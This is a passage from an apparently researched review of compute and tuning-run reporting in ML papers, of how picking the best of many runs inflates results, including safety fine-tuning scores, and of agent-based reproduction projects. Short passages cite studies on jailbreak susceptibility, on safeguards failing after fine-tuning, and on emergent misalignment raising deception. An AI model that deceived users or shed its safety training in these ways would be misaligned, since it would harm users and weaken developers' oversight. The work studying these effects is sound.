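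They then had a language model, GPT-4o mini, read each paper and extract the number of GPUs, their type and memory, and any mention of running time. By their count, 16.51% of papers gave the number of GPUs, 24.22% the type and 12.86% the model's running time. They call this a serious reporting gap.

Some of the survey's figures are inconsistent and need correcting before use. The abstract describes 6,517 published papers, but that total includes rejected or withdrawn papers, 628 by the arithmetic in the appendix and 613 according to the main text. The survey also gives two figures for the share of papers that name a GPU type, 16.8% and 24.22%. The sentence with the first figure also gives 24.7% for memory. Its two percentages are close to those given later for GPU number and GPU type, so they are probably mislabeled. If so, about one paper in six gives the number of GPUs and about one in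 four gives the type.

There is a larger problem with the check on the language model's accuracy. For 312 papers, Hao and colleagues surveyed the first authors, and two researchers read the papers without seeing the model's results. According to the text, the researchers found the number of GPUs in 172 papers, the type in 141 and the hours in 249, while the model found the number of GPUs in only 116. If so, the model missed about a third of the GPU numbers that the researchers found, and the headline rates are much too low.

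The arithmetic suggests another explanation. Hao and colleagues also give the gap between what authors told them and what the model found, as a percentage for each item. The supposed hand counts reproduce those percentages exactly:

| Item | Papers whose authors supplied it in the survey | Papers in which readers supposedly found it | Second column divided by first | Stated gap between authors and model |
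|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | 288 | 172 | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| Type of GPU | 292 | 141 | 48.3% | 48.3% |
| GPU-hours | 281 | 249 | 88.6% | 88.6% |

A match in all three rows is very unlikely to be chance, so 172, 141 and 249 are almost certainly counts of papers in which the information was missing. The model would then have found the number of GPUs in 116 papers, the GPU type in 151 and GPU-hours in 32. On the other reading, 80% of papers would give GPU-hours but only 55% the number of GPUs, which would be strange. But if the counts are of missing information, the published hand check does not show how many disclosures the model overlooked.

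Other evidence also suggests that the headline rates are too low. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, tested GPT-4o mini on a similar task, using passages that people had already labelled. It missed about 16% of the GPU names, and about 20% when both name and number had to be right. It also reported some hardware wrongly, which partly offsets the omissions. Hao and colleagues gave the model a list of chips to choose from, which left out the H100. Chen and colleagues, using a stronger model and shorter passages, found an identifiable GPU in 49.6% of papers, about twice the share in the earlier survey. The two surveys covered different years and conferences, but most of the papers in both are about language, so some of the difference probably comes from the extraction.

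### What authors report when asked directly

The survey of authors gives information that no reading of papers could. Hao and colleagues recruited 229 first authors through university mailing lists and social media, paid each with a $20 gift card, and let each describe up to five papers. For 140 papers they could compare the number of GPUs in the text with the author's own answer:

- in 65 papers (46.4%), the author had used more GPUs than the paper stated
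- in 21 (15.0%), the author had used fewer
- in 54 (38.6%), the numbers matched

Some respondents said they had used the extra GPUs for experiments left out of the final paper, a use that counts as development compute. Others said they had used several machines with different numbers of GPUs and reported only the machine that ran the largest set of experiments. Neither explanation suggests an intent to mislead.

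The 46.4% is a share of papers, so it doesn't measure how much compute goes unreported. An author who used eight GPUs for a day and reported four may have omitted less compute than one who reported all eight but left out a month of tuning. Some of the mismatches must come from faulty memories, errors in extraction, and the wording of the survey question, which simply asked how many GPUs the author "used in this paper". The 21 papers with a mismatch in the other direction give a rough idea of this noise. If errors were equally likely in both directions, about 21 of the 65 would be noise too, leaving 44 papers, or 31%, with real under-reporting. This is a guess, since errors may well not be symmetrical. It is also unclear how Hao and colleagues arrived at 140 papers when the model had found a number in only 116.

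The volunteers were probably not typical either. By the corrected counts, the model found a GPU type in 151 of the 312 surveyed papers, or 48%, twice the rate in the main sample. People who agree to answer questions about their computing may also report it more carefully in their papers, so under-reporting could be worse among other authors.

### Naming a chip and reporting its use

Chen and colleagues examined 13,921 papers from the main programmes of three ACL conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled 400 papers by hand and compared four language models on them before choosing DeepSeek-V3.2 for the full set. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its findings that were correct with the share of true mentions it found, was 0.933 for GPU names and 0.879 for name and number together. For most of the 400 papers, the authors had stated in a 2025 checklist that they reported such details.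 The test is therefore better evidence of how well the model reads disclosures than of how often it finds one that doesn't exist.

Reporting became much more common over the period:

| | 2020 | 2025 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names an identifiable GPU | about 30% | 57% | 49.6% |
| Gives both the GPU and the number used | about 15% | 49% | 38.5% |

Some of the remaining papers had no GPU details to report, because they used no GPU or relied on a commercial model running on hardware unknown to the authors. Chen and colleagues count these with the papers that used GPUs and did not mention them, so 57% understates the reporting rate among papers that had GPU details to report.

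Readers cannot work out how much compute a paper used from its hardware alone, since the same eight chips may have run for an hour or a month. Chen and colleagues took 240 papers that reported GPUs, 15 from each conference in each year, and checked them by hand for any indication of consumption, such as running time, number of runs or token count. They found at least one in 92 of the papers (38.3%), but the information varied so much that they could not convert it to a common unit like GPU-hours without further assumptions.

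They read only the passages that mentioned GPUs, so they may have missed running times given elsewhere in a paper. The sample also gives a small conference the same weight as a large one. Multiplying the two shares (49.6% and 38.3%) therefore gives only a rough estimate, which is that about a fifth of all papers name their GPUs and give some indication of how much they were used. Fewer would give enough detail to calculate total GPU use.

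### Counts of tuning runs

There is less evidence on the number of tuning runs, which matters more for judging whether the authors picked a lucky result. *State of the Art* (Gundersen and Kjensmo, 2018) checked 400 papers from two long-running AI conferences against a list of what a reader needs to reproduce the work. No paper documented every item, and on average papers documented 20–30% of the items in each of the list's three groups (method, data and experiment). These papers predate large language models and the main conferences' checklists.

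Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, studied 10,405 sets of answers to the ACL checklist. They found that authors reported more about hyperparameters and efficiency after the checklist was introduced. This is the best historical evidence that such a checklist has some effect, but the answers are self-reported.

Neither of the two recent surveys counts tuning runs separately. Chen and colleagues accepted a stated number of runs as one sign of consumption, so at most 38.3% of the papers they checked stated that number in the passages they read. Other papers might state it in an appendix on hyperparameters.

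The current NeurIPS question on experimental settings covers hyperparameters and "how they were chosen". NeurIPS no longer asks for the range considered, as it did in 2019, and does not ask how many settings the authors tried. The three papers from 2026 all answered "yes" to the question, but they report different amounts of detail. Osband lists the ranges of the searches. Robinson reports choosing one setting by searching over several values with three seeds each. Zhang and colleagues used the same learning rate for all 54 models, and their appendix on training settings does not explain how they chose it.

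The range of values tried for each setting does not show how many runs a search took. A search over five learning rates and four batch sizes with three seeds takes 60 runs, but a reader given only the highest and lowest values of each setting cannot tell it from a search with six runs. Asking for the number of runs as well would fix this.

### Whether checklists change behaviour

GPU reporting in the papers themselves rose between 2020 and 2025, so authors have changed what they report as well as how they answer checklists. It is less clear that checklists caused the change, because language research moved to large models during the same years and more authors had GPUs to report. Hao and colleagues observe that conferences with firmer requirements tend to have higher reporting rates, but those conferences also differ in subject and in the kind of work they accept. Reporting also varies among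 the ACL conferences, even though they now use nearly the same checklist. At EMNLP, 54.8% of papers named a GPU, compared with 31.1% at NAACL. NAACL does not take place every year, which may explain part of that gap.

The ACL checklist covers the compute budget as well as the equipment, yet most papers that name a GPU don't indicate how long it ran. Authors can name a chip in a few seconds when the paper is finished, but to report total GPU-hours or the number of runs, they need records from the start of the project. Checklists seem to have worked for information that authors can supply from memory, and much less well for information they have to collect.

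Magnusson and colleagues found that papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. Better papers may be able to truthfully answer "yes" more often, but an author who sees this pattern also has an incentive to say "yes" when in doubt. According to a footnote in the Communications of the ACM article, NeurIPS generally does not enforce its request strictly, and a description of the hardware and training set-up is usually enough.

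NeurIPS could test whether the wording of its compute question changes what authors record or only what they tick. Its organisers already run randomised experiments on the review process each year, according to the NeurIPS handbook. They could give half the authors the current question and the other half separate boxes for GPU-hours, number of runs and compute outside the reported experiments, then compare the papers.

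### Should reporting be compulsory?

In "Please Report Your Compute", published in Communications of the ACM, researchers at Epoch AI called for compute reporting to become a norm of the field. They checked the papers that won awards or honourable mentions at three leading conferences in 2021 and found that none stated its compute in unambiguous terms such as FLOP. They argue that these figures would help people repeat experiments and show how much progress comes from better methods and how much from larger budgets. They say the figures would also show who can afford to train large models and help governments decide which models need special review. They do not propose that conferences refuse papers without a figure.

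Most projects are small enough that such a rule would add little work, although the extra work is the usual objection to it. The accepted papers in the survey by Hao and colleagues used a median of four GPUs, and an author who keeps a log of jobs can multiply GPUs by hours in a spreadsheet. Osband evidently knew roughly how long the experiments took and could have given an estimate in one sentence. The objection has some force for a large project with many machines and several teams. The Epoch AI researchers accept that compute for tuning is harder to count than compute for the final run, and they ask the makers of training software to build in automatic measurement. A rule that accepted estimates and required exact figures only above a certain size would remove most of the burden.

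Poorly funded groups worry instead that reviewers who see that a team used two old GPUs may trust its results less or demand larger experiments that it cannot afford. There is limited evidence for this. Hao and colleagues found that papers rejected by ICLR had used fewer GPUs on average than accepted ones, but the two distributions were very similar and the comparison cannot show that reviewers reacted to the hardware. Chen and colleagues found that papers with ten times the GPU capability ranked 3.5 percentile points higher in citations within their topic and year, but adding capability to their statistical model explained only 0.4% more of the variation. Because citations reflect readers' choices rather than reviewers', this result does not rule out bias in review.

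COLM deals with the problem by reminding reviewers that most researchers lack large-scale compute. A conference could go further by hiding the hardware from reviewers but showing them the number of tuning runs for each method. Reviewers need the run counts to judge whether a method won because its authors tuned it harder, so this would be better than collecting the figures only after accepting a paper. It would also help small groups, which are the most likely to lose to a competitor with a larger tuning budget and often cannot prove that this happened.

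Companies may object that compute figures reveal trade secrets. A competitor who knows the GPU-hours and the chip can estimate the total FLOP and, with a guess at the amount of data, the size of the model. Published conference papers show little sign that this concern keeps companies from naming their hardware. After accounting for year, conference and topic, Chen and colleagues found that papers with industry authors were 0.9 percentage points less likely to name a GPU, with a 95% interval from 4.5 points less likely to 2.7 points more likely. That result covers only work that companies chose to publish at these conferences, and hardware is less revealing than total compute. A strict reporting rule might lead companies to publish sensitive work on their own websites, without peer review.

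An exemption for real secrets would be sensible, provided that authors have to claim it openly. It need not cover everything, since a company can state that it made 40 tuning runs, or that the whole project took 17 times the compute of the final run, without revealing how much compute it used.

On balance, there is a good case for requiring a short disclosure of the chip, the approximate GPU-hours, the number of tuning runs for each method compared, and a rough figure for everything left out. Conferences should also separate "not applicable" from "not available". A disclosure rule would not ensure that the figures are accurate, because no conference routinely compares what authors write with the logs of the machines they used. Some authors told Hao and colleagues about GPUs missing from their papers, but they did so voluntarily, in a survey.

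## Experiments on how tuning effort changes results

Publishing only the best of many runs makes a method look better than it is, even if the runs differ only in their random seeds or in settings that have no real effect. A reader who knows the number of runs can estimate the size of this error. Several research groups have also measured how much of a published improvement remains when the older method is tuned as carefully as the new one.

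### The expected best of several runs

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, gave a formula for the score a researcher should expect from the best of n runs:

expected best of n = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

Here V is the score of one run, and the sum covers every observed score v. P(V ≤ v) is the share of runs that scored v or lower. The best of n runs scores v or lower only if all n runs do, which has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ if the runs are independent. Subtracting the probability that all n runs score below v leaves the probability that the best run scores exactly v.

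For example, suppose a model answered safely 87%, 89%, 90%, 91% and 93% of the time in five runs, an average of 90%. To estimate the expected best of two runs, we weight the top score by 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, the bottom score by 0.2² = 0.04, and the scores between them in the same way. The weighted sum is 91.1%, so a researcher who did two runs and reported the better one would, on average, report about a point more than the five-run average.

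The formula assumes that the runs are independent draws from the same distribution, as they are when only the seed changes or when a program picks settings at random. The assumption fails when researchers adjust the settings by hand after each result, because later runs then depend on earlier ones. The formula also does not cover budgets larger than the number of runs the researchers made.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimate is too low on average for any n above 1, unless every run scores the same. This happens because the formula can count the same run twice. In the example, the unbiased estimate is 91.4%, the average of the better score over the ten possible pairs of different runs. The error matters most when n is close to the number of runs. In one simulation with 25 runs per model, the formula put the wrong neural network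 ahead for budgets of 20 to 25. Tang and colleagues also found that a common way of calculating 95% intervals performed badly. With 50 runs, the intervals for the best of 20 contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

### How much luck can add to a safety result

Suppose that runs of one safety fine-tune give harmful answers 10% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. This spread is realistic. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers repeated their training with three seeds, and the rate at which the models complied with harmful requests had standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.5 points. If the rates follow a bell curve, selection has this effect:

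| Number of runs | Expected lead of the best run over the average | Harmful-answer rate in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0% |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 7.7% |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 6.3% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 5.0% |

With 100 runs, the developer would appear to have halved the rate without improving the method. A reader who knows the run count and the standard deviation can subtract the lead expected from luck. If the best of 20 runs of a new method reaches 6.3% and a single run of the old method scores 10%, luck alone could explain the whole difference. An approximate run count is enough because the lead grows slowly, with an increase from 20 runs to 40 adding only about 0.6 points.

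Testing the chosen model on fresh requests also helps, but how much this corrects its score depends on why the models' scores varied. Some of the variation comes from chance in the sampled answers. With 200 requests, one answer to each and a true rate of 10%, that chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 2.1 percentage points. If this were the only source of variation, all 20 models would be equally safe, and the chosen one would score about 10% on a fresh test.

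If different seeds produce models that really differ in safety, the chosen model is better than average and a fresh test will also show 6.3%. Anyone who uses that model gets the benefit, but another developer who follows the recipe once should still expect 10%. If half the variance comes from real differences between models and half from test noise, the fresh test should show about 8.1%.

To find out whether a method is better, researchers have to train again with new seeds. *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026) chose a learning rate for each method on three seeds and warned that the winning score on those seeds was optimistic. It then reran one selected pair on ten seeds that had not been used for the choice.

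### Comparisons in which every method gets careful tuning

Doubts about unequal tuning predate today's chatbots. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic and colleagues, 2018) re-tested a family of image generators. Dodge and colleagues cite it among several studies that found competing methods comparable, with no clear advantage even over baselines. Melis and colleagues (2018) did similar work on language models. According to *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026), two published improvements on a standard design turned out to come from more careful tuning, and the standard design performed best when tuning was fair.

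Which model performs better can also depend on the tuning budget. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random settings each for logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and a neural network, both judging the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten tries, and the neural network did with more. The researchers also estimated that random search would need 55 runs and 18 GPU-days to reach, in expectation, the published score of BiDAF, a question-answering model. The original BiDAF paper did not describe a search.

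**Optimizers.** An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. AdamW has long been the standard choice for language models, and developers of newer optimizers have commonly claimed that theirs train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten of these newer optimizers with AdamW on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For each optimizer, they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly reduced the error, and continued until no single change helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and data, and for six more they retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted between combinations. They then extrapolated from all 12 to choose settings for the largest models.

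No other optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times. Weak baselines explain much of the difference from earlier claims. In a recipe that several earlier papers had used as their baseline, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. Soap, one of the other optimizers, had been compared in its own paper with a separately tuned AdamW, and that paper's claim of 1.4 times came closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

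Giving every optimizer the same settings would not have been fair either. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, worked best at about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. In one experiment, doubling Soap's learning rate from its best value erased its lead over Mars, another optimizer. Wen and colleagues found Muon among the fastest optimizers, but another careful study done at the same time ranked Mars above it. They attribute the disagreement largely to the other group's smaller batches (the amount of data processed before each update), and partly to its lighter tuning of larger models.

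**LoRA variants.** Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. They compared nine newer variants with the original on models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters and searched a wide range of learning rates for each. The table gives the accuracy of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, on mathematics problems, averaged over three runs.

| Learning rate | Original LoRA | PiSSA (a variant) |
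|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% |

PiSSA wins by more than 4 points at the lowest of these rates and loses by more than 4 at the highest, so a paper that used only one of those two rates would report a large win or a large loss. With each method at its best rate, they differ by 0.2 points, less than the variation between runs. Lee and colleagues trace the difference in best rates to the starting point of training. On another small model, PiSSA started where the error curved about ten times as sharply, and it needed steps about a tenth as large.

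Across all experiments in one study of LoRA variants, the methods' best scores were within 1–2% of one another. Of 64 earlier papers on LoRA variants, 46 had used a fixed learning rate. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) found the same pattern. At a very low learning rate, one variant beat the original LoRA by 11 points on school mathematics, but across the full range of learning rates, the original's best score was higher than those of most variants.

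Equal tuning tends to shrink the differences between methods, but some remain. In *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026), a new method called PivotLoRA led the original LoRA by 0.139 on a scale from 0 to 1 before the baselines' learning rates were tuned, and by 0.045 afterwards. Its lead over another variant, LoRA+, fell from 0.335 to 0.031. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, Li, Lu and Liu (2026) tuned six methods separately and found that a variant called DoRA still scored higher than the original LoRA in most comparisons, though it usually also lost somewhat more of what the model had learned before.

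**Reasoning models.** A lucky test run can mislead just as a lucky training run can. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested published models that other groups had trained to solve mathematics problems. One popular test, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. The team ran this test ten times on each model, changing the seed that controls how the model samples its answers.

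Further reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model, produced no significant improvement in most of the resulting models. The exception was DeepScaleR, which averaged 37.0% on AIME 2024 against 28.7% for the starting model. The starting model's score had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so the best of ten tests of that unchanged model would average about 36%. Reporting only the best test could therefore produce nearly all of DeepScaleR's gain without further training. Fine-tuning on worked examples did give consistent improvements, as did reinforcement learning that started from a base model.

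Hochlehnert and colleagues did not retrain any models, so the variation across their ten seeds reflects only chance in testing. Li and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment, DataFlex-RL, that varied the training seed. It compared 13 reinforcement learning configurations over 12 matched seeds and found no statistically reliable gains from the data selection methods it tested. Few research groups can afford to repeat reinforcement learning runs that many times.

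### Seeds, data order and learning rates in safety experiments

Experiments on safety training are smaller and usually repeat each run only two to five times. They suggest that large effects are stable but modest differences between methods often are not. In the five-seed experiment by Fraser and colleagues, every model became more harmful. The Llama models were more harmful on average when they sampled their answers more randomly, but the results for different seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one model could have concluded the opposite.

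*Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, using three recipes and two random seeds. Across many saved checkpoints, the largest gap between seeds was 2.3 points in the rate of unsafe answers and 8 points in the rate of wrongly refused harmless requests. Typical gaps were smaller, and the effects of changing the training data were much larger than either gap. But a developer could more easily improve the reported rate of wrongful refusals than the rate of unsafe answers by choosing the run with the better result, and papers often use both measures to claim a good balance.

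Small tests make this problem worse. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports two complete runs of the same safety configuration. Before an attempt to undo the safety training, the runs' harm scores differed by 8 points. Afterwards, their refusal rates differed by 20 points, which is only two answers because the test had ten prompts.

Chance can also decide which method wins. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compared two defences meant to keep a model safe through later fine-tuning. RepNoise had beaten BECON in two conditions of the main experiment, which used one seed. The researchers then trained both with two more seeds. These are the harmfulness scores in one condition, where lower is better:

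| Defence | Original seed | Second seed | Third seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |

In both repeated conditions, RepNoise won only with the original seed, although in the second that result was good enough to keep its average slightly ahead, at 32.7 against 33.4. The repeats covered only conditions that RepNoise had won, so they cannot show whether any of BECON's wins would also reverse. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced one safeguard, acknowledges that some claims that a safeguard survives later fine-tuning have held under certain training settings and failed under others.

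The order of the training examples affects results. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 75 base models the same safety post-training twice each, changing only the order of the data. The 150 resulting models differed in how often they complied with harmful requests. Data order accounted for 19% of that variance (95% interval 11–37%), differences between pretraining runs on the same data for 32%, and the choice of pretraining data for 49%. Repeating only the fine-tuning therefore understates how much a result could change for someone who starts from another base model.

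These models had 1 billion parameters, but chance affects larger models too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times with different seeds. Accuracy varied more across those runs than it did with any change to the data or recipe that the paper tested. The language and length of the model's reasoning barely changed, so the amount of noise can depend on what is measured.

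Evidence on learning rates is mixed. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* tested a model that sorts safe prompts from unsafe ones. Halving the planned learning rate raised the model's score by 1.7 points, and doubling the rate lowered it by 5.8. *DataRx* (2026) fine-tuned three models for ordinary tasks and found that a tenfold higher rate made them lose substantially more of their safety training. The higher rate also generally improved task accuracy, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy will tend to choose the less safe setting. But *SPQR* (2025) found that safety methods kept the same ranking over a hundredfold range of learning rates, though all did worse at higher rates. A comparison of methods can therefore be sound even if the absolute safety scores apply to only one learning rate.

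The evidence is similarly divided on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried different learning schedules on one such dataset and found no strong runs that fit the data equally well but were better aligned. The broadest comparison, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), covers eight models and 13 datasets but uses only one seed for each of the 104 combinations, because repeats would have needed much more compute. Its finding that deception increased across models is unlikely to be caused by the choice of seed, but a small difference between two models could be.

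### Tuning as legitimate engineering

Choosing the best run is justified when the claim is about a particular model, provided that the developer tests that model on requests that played no part in the choice. Users receive one finished model, and they would rather have the safest of 20 than an average one. Trying many learning rates is also useful, since a good method can produce a poor model if the learning rate is bad.

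If researchers use 40 tuning runs on a new method before claiming it is better than an old one, they should give the old one a comparable chance to improve. The LoRA results show how easily researchers can mistake a gain over a badly tuned baseline for an advance.

It is hard to say how much tuning gives each method a comparable chance. Dodge and colleagues point out that giving methods the same number of runs may be unfair if one has more settings to search or takes longer to train. Researchers may also have spent years learning good settings for an established method, and nobody can count that experience in its budget. A result is easier to interpret when the method with the smaller tuning budget wins, because more tuning for that method would not overturn the conclusion. When the method with the larger budget wins, a reader cannot tell whether the method or the budget was responsible.

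Wen and colleagues avoided the problem by tuning every optimizer until changing any single setting no longer helped, which takes a lot of compute. Searching only the settings that matter most, separately for each method, takes less. In the Gemma experiment by Lee and colleagues, PiSSA reached at most 16.1% when they fixed a low learning rate and tuned only the batch size. When they fixed any of three batch sizes and tuned the learning rate, it reached about 20.6%. If only a few tuning runs are possible, they should therefore go to learning rates.

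Cost is a weak excuse for skipping extra runs in ordinary fine-tuning. At $59 a run, repeating the earlier 70-billion-parameter example with ten seeds would cost less than $600. Yet when Li and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on fine-tuning methods, only nine documented training both the new method and its main rival more than once and reported the resulting uncertainty. Only seven documented using separate validation data to choose among at least three learning rates for each method.

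### Which form of reporting helps most

The most useful thing to publish is a list of all runs, including failed ones, in the order they were run, with their settings, seeds and scores. Readers can calculate everything else from it. They can also see whether the researchers searched at random or adjusted the settings after each result, which determines whether the expected-best formula applies. Wen and colleagues put their run logs online, so this is feasible even for a large study.

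A curve of expected score against budget is a good summary when the runs were independent. It shows someone who has enough compute for five runs which method to choose, which a single best score cannot show. It is a poor summary of hand tuning, and readers cannot check from the curve alone which settings produced it.

The number of tuning runs for each method is more useful for a developer to publish than the search range, which mainly helps people who want to tune the method on their own data. Dodge and colleagues recommend reporting both, along with how researchers chose the settings and the measure they used to pick a winner.

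A run count is much more informative with an estimate of the spread in scores, which requires repeating the final settings with new seeds. Three repeats, a common number in safety papers, are too few. If three runs give a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about 1 to 12.6, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. Ten runs with the same standard deviation narrow the interval to between 1.4 and 3.7. A company could publish the average and spread of ten such repeats, and the released model's score on fresh requests, without revealing its training recipe.

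## Attempts to replicate published results, including safety fine-tuning

Repeating a training run with new seeds helps show whether a result was luck, but a team that reruns its own code also repeats its own bugs. Other people have to find those bugs, and until recently few had the time. In the summer of 2026, two large projects used coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision, to do this work on papers from ICML 2026.

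### The Hugging Face reproductions

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, organised the larger project with AlphaXiv, a website for discussing papers. From 15 July to 2 August, anyone with a coding agent could pick an accepted paper and have the agent test its main claims. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* required the agent to attempt its own version even if the authors had published no code, and to keep a public logbook of its commands, outputs, hardware, running time and cost.

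In August, Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reported that 1,221 participants had published 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in the 19 days. An automated judge found:

- at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers
- full reproduction of 266 papers (12%)
- at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%
- conflicting results from independent teams in 242 papers (11%)

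Abid also gives a total of 35,908 claims, which would be 16 per paper. The two people at the top of the leaderboard covered far fewer, between five and six per logbook. The total comes to 5.3 claims per logbook, so it probably counts a claim again each time another team tested it, though it may instead include claims from papers that nobody attempted.

A language model, GLM-5.2, read each logbook and gave a verdict on every claim. Under Hugging Face's scoring rules, a full reproduction or a full falsification earned two points, and a "toy" test, on a reduced scale or a narrower question, earned one. The equal reward for falsification removes the usual incentive to agree with the authors, but the verdict depends on what the participant chose to test.

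A commenter on a post by ProCreations, the second-place participant, rebuilt the leaderboard from its public records and found 405 claims that the judge had marked verified in some logbooks and falsified in others. One was a mathematical result that covers values of a parameter up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested 2/3 at 60 network widths and found that the result failed. Another participant tested four lower values at three widths, attributed a near miss at 0.66 to slow convergence, and reported that the result held. The judge accepted both logbooks, and both described their experiments fairly. Of the 267 claims that ProCreations falsified, 142 were marked verified in another participant's logbook.

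Many logbooks also tested less than the paper had. Hugging Face offered the first 750 participants who asked $20 of computing credit, which pays for ten hours on one H100 at $2 an hour. The credits ran out within two days of the start. Participants were supposed to run a properly scaled experiment wherever one was feasible, but some did much less. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, gave five mathematics problems to a small commercial model to test a paper about recommending AI agents to users. Other checks needed no experiment. ProCreations, in *Falsification logbook*, rejected all six claims of a paper on relational reasoning after a few seconds of arithmetic on its published figures. One claim was a drop of 45%, but the paper's own data gave 35%. The correction is useful, but it does not show whether the models would behave the same way in a second test.

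The rules also let participants replace a commercial model with an open one of similar class, which kept costs down. The result still counted as a full reproduction if the model was not the paper's own contribution. For a safety result, this substitution would be a serious change, because models differ widely in how readily they refuse harmful requests.

Neither the 51% nor the 23% is a failure rate for ICML, because participants picked their own papers and one verified claim was enough for a paper to count toward the 51%. The individual errors are better evidence. Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness, counterexamples that appear only in longer experiments, a loss function that differs between the theory and the code, and filler tokens that distorted an evaluation. Authors confirmed several findings and began corrections, but some supposed falsifications were wrong when people checked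 them.

### The cost of a full rerun

The other project gave participants less choice. SAI, a group co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, took all 168 papers that ICML 2026 selected for oral presentation, out of 23,918 submissions. Its agents downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the output with the paper. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), only 104 of the papers had open code, and SAI completed 105 reproductions. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in eight.

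Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* gives the same counts of 34 and eight but takes them from 92 papers with at least five testable claims. The share of papers with more than 80% of their claims reproduced is therefore 7.6% or 8.7%, depending on the account. This difference matters less than how SAI treated experiments that it had not started, had stopped early or could not fit on its hardware. The median paper had 28–30% of its claims reproduced when SAI counted these experiments as failures, and 42–50% when it left them out.

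SAI estimates that rerunning one of these papers in full at Google's public cloud prices would cost a median of about $8,900. Seventeen would cost more than $100,000, and the most expensive nearly $2.2 million. The Hugging Face credit would cover about 0.2% of the median cost. Participants could spend their own money, and the oral papers may cost more to rerun than most, but the gap explains why so many logbooks describe reduced tests.

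Some papers had problems that more money would not have solved. Four depended on models that their owners had since withdrawn. One reported that its method trains only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released checkpoint had 6.31% of them trained. Another included a table of scores from a judge model that does not appear in its code.

### Where attempts get stuck

Most people who fail to rerun a paper never write it up, though some complain to the authors on GitHub, the website where most researchers publish code. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReproRepo*, collected 7,553 such complaints about 1,149 papers from three machine learning conferences and sorted them into four kinds of failure:

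| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Immediate crash | A missing module stops the program at the start |
| Late crash | Training runs out of memory halfway through |
| Wrong setup, no crash | The released settings or checkpoint differ from the paper's |
| Wrong number, no crash | The code finishes but its result disagrees with the paper |

Setups that were wrong but did not crash accounted for 52–59% of complaints in every conference and track. They are also the most dangerous problem for anyone repeating a safety fine-tune. After a crash, the user knows that something is missing, but a run with the wrong data mix finishes normally and produces a refusal rate, so the user may blame the method.

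The collection includes only papers with at least one complaint, so it cannot show how many papers fail. Users may stop at the first obstacle, and a paper that nobody tries to use will have no complaints.

AI agents can find many of these problems without running any code. Li, Wei and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the papers and code but hid the complaints, and asked what was likely to go wrong. For about 90% of papers, at least one of the ten problems it considered most likely was related to a real complaint. This cost about $1.30 per paper. It identified exactly the same problem much less often, for 60% of the papers from ICLR 2026. It was weakest on late crashes and wrong numbers, which usually appear only when somebody runs the code.

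*Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, instead used a random sample of 100 experimental papers from NeurIPS 2025, so its figures describe the conference's experimental papers as a whole. Of the 100 papers, 87 had released code. There were only eight for which the auditing system could find code that produced every result it traced. The usual faults were incomplete code and differences between what the paper described and what the code did. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the system's findings and judged 1.7% wrong and another 8% trivial.

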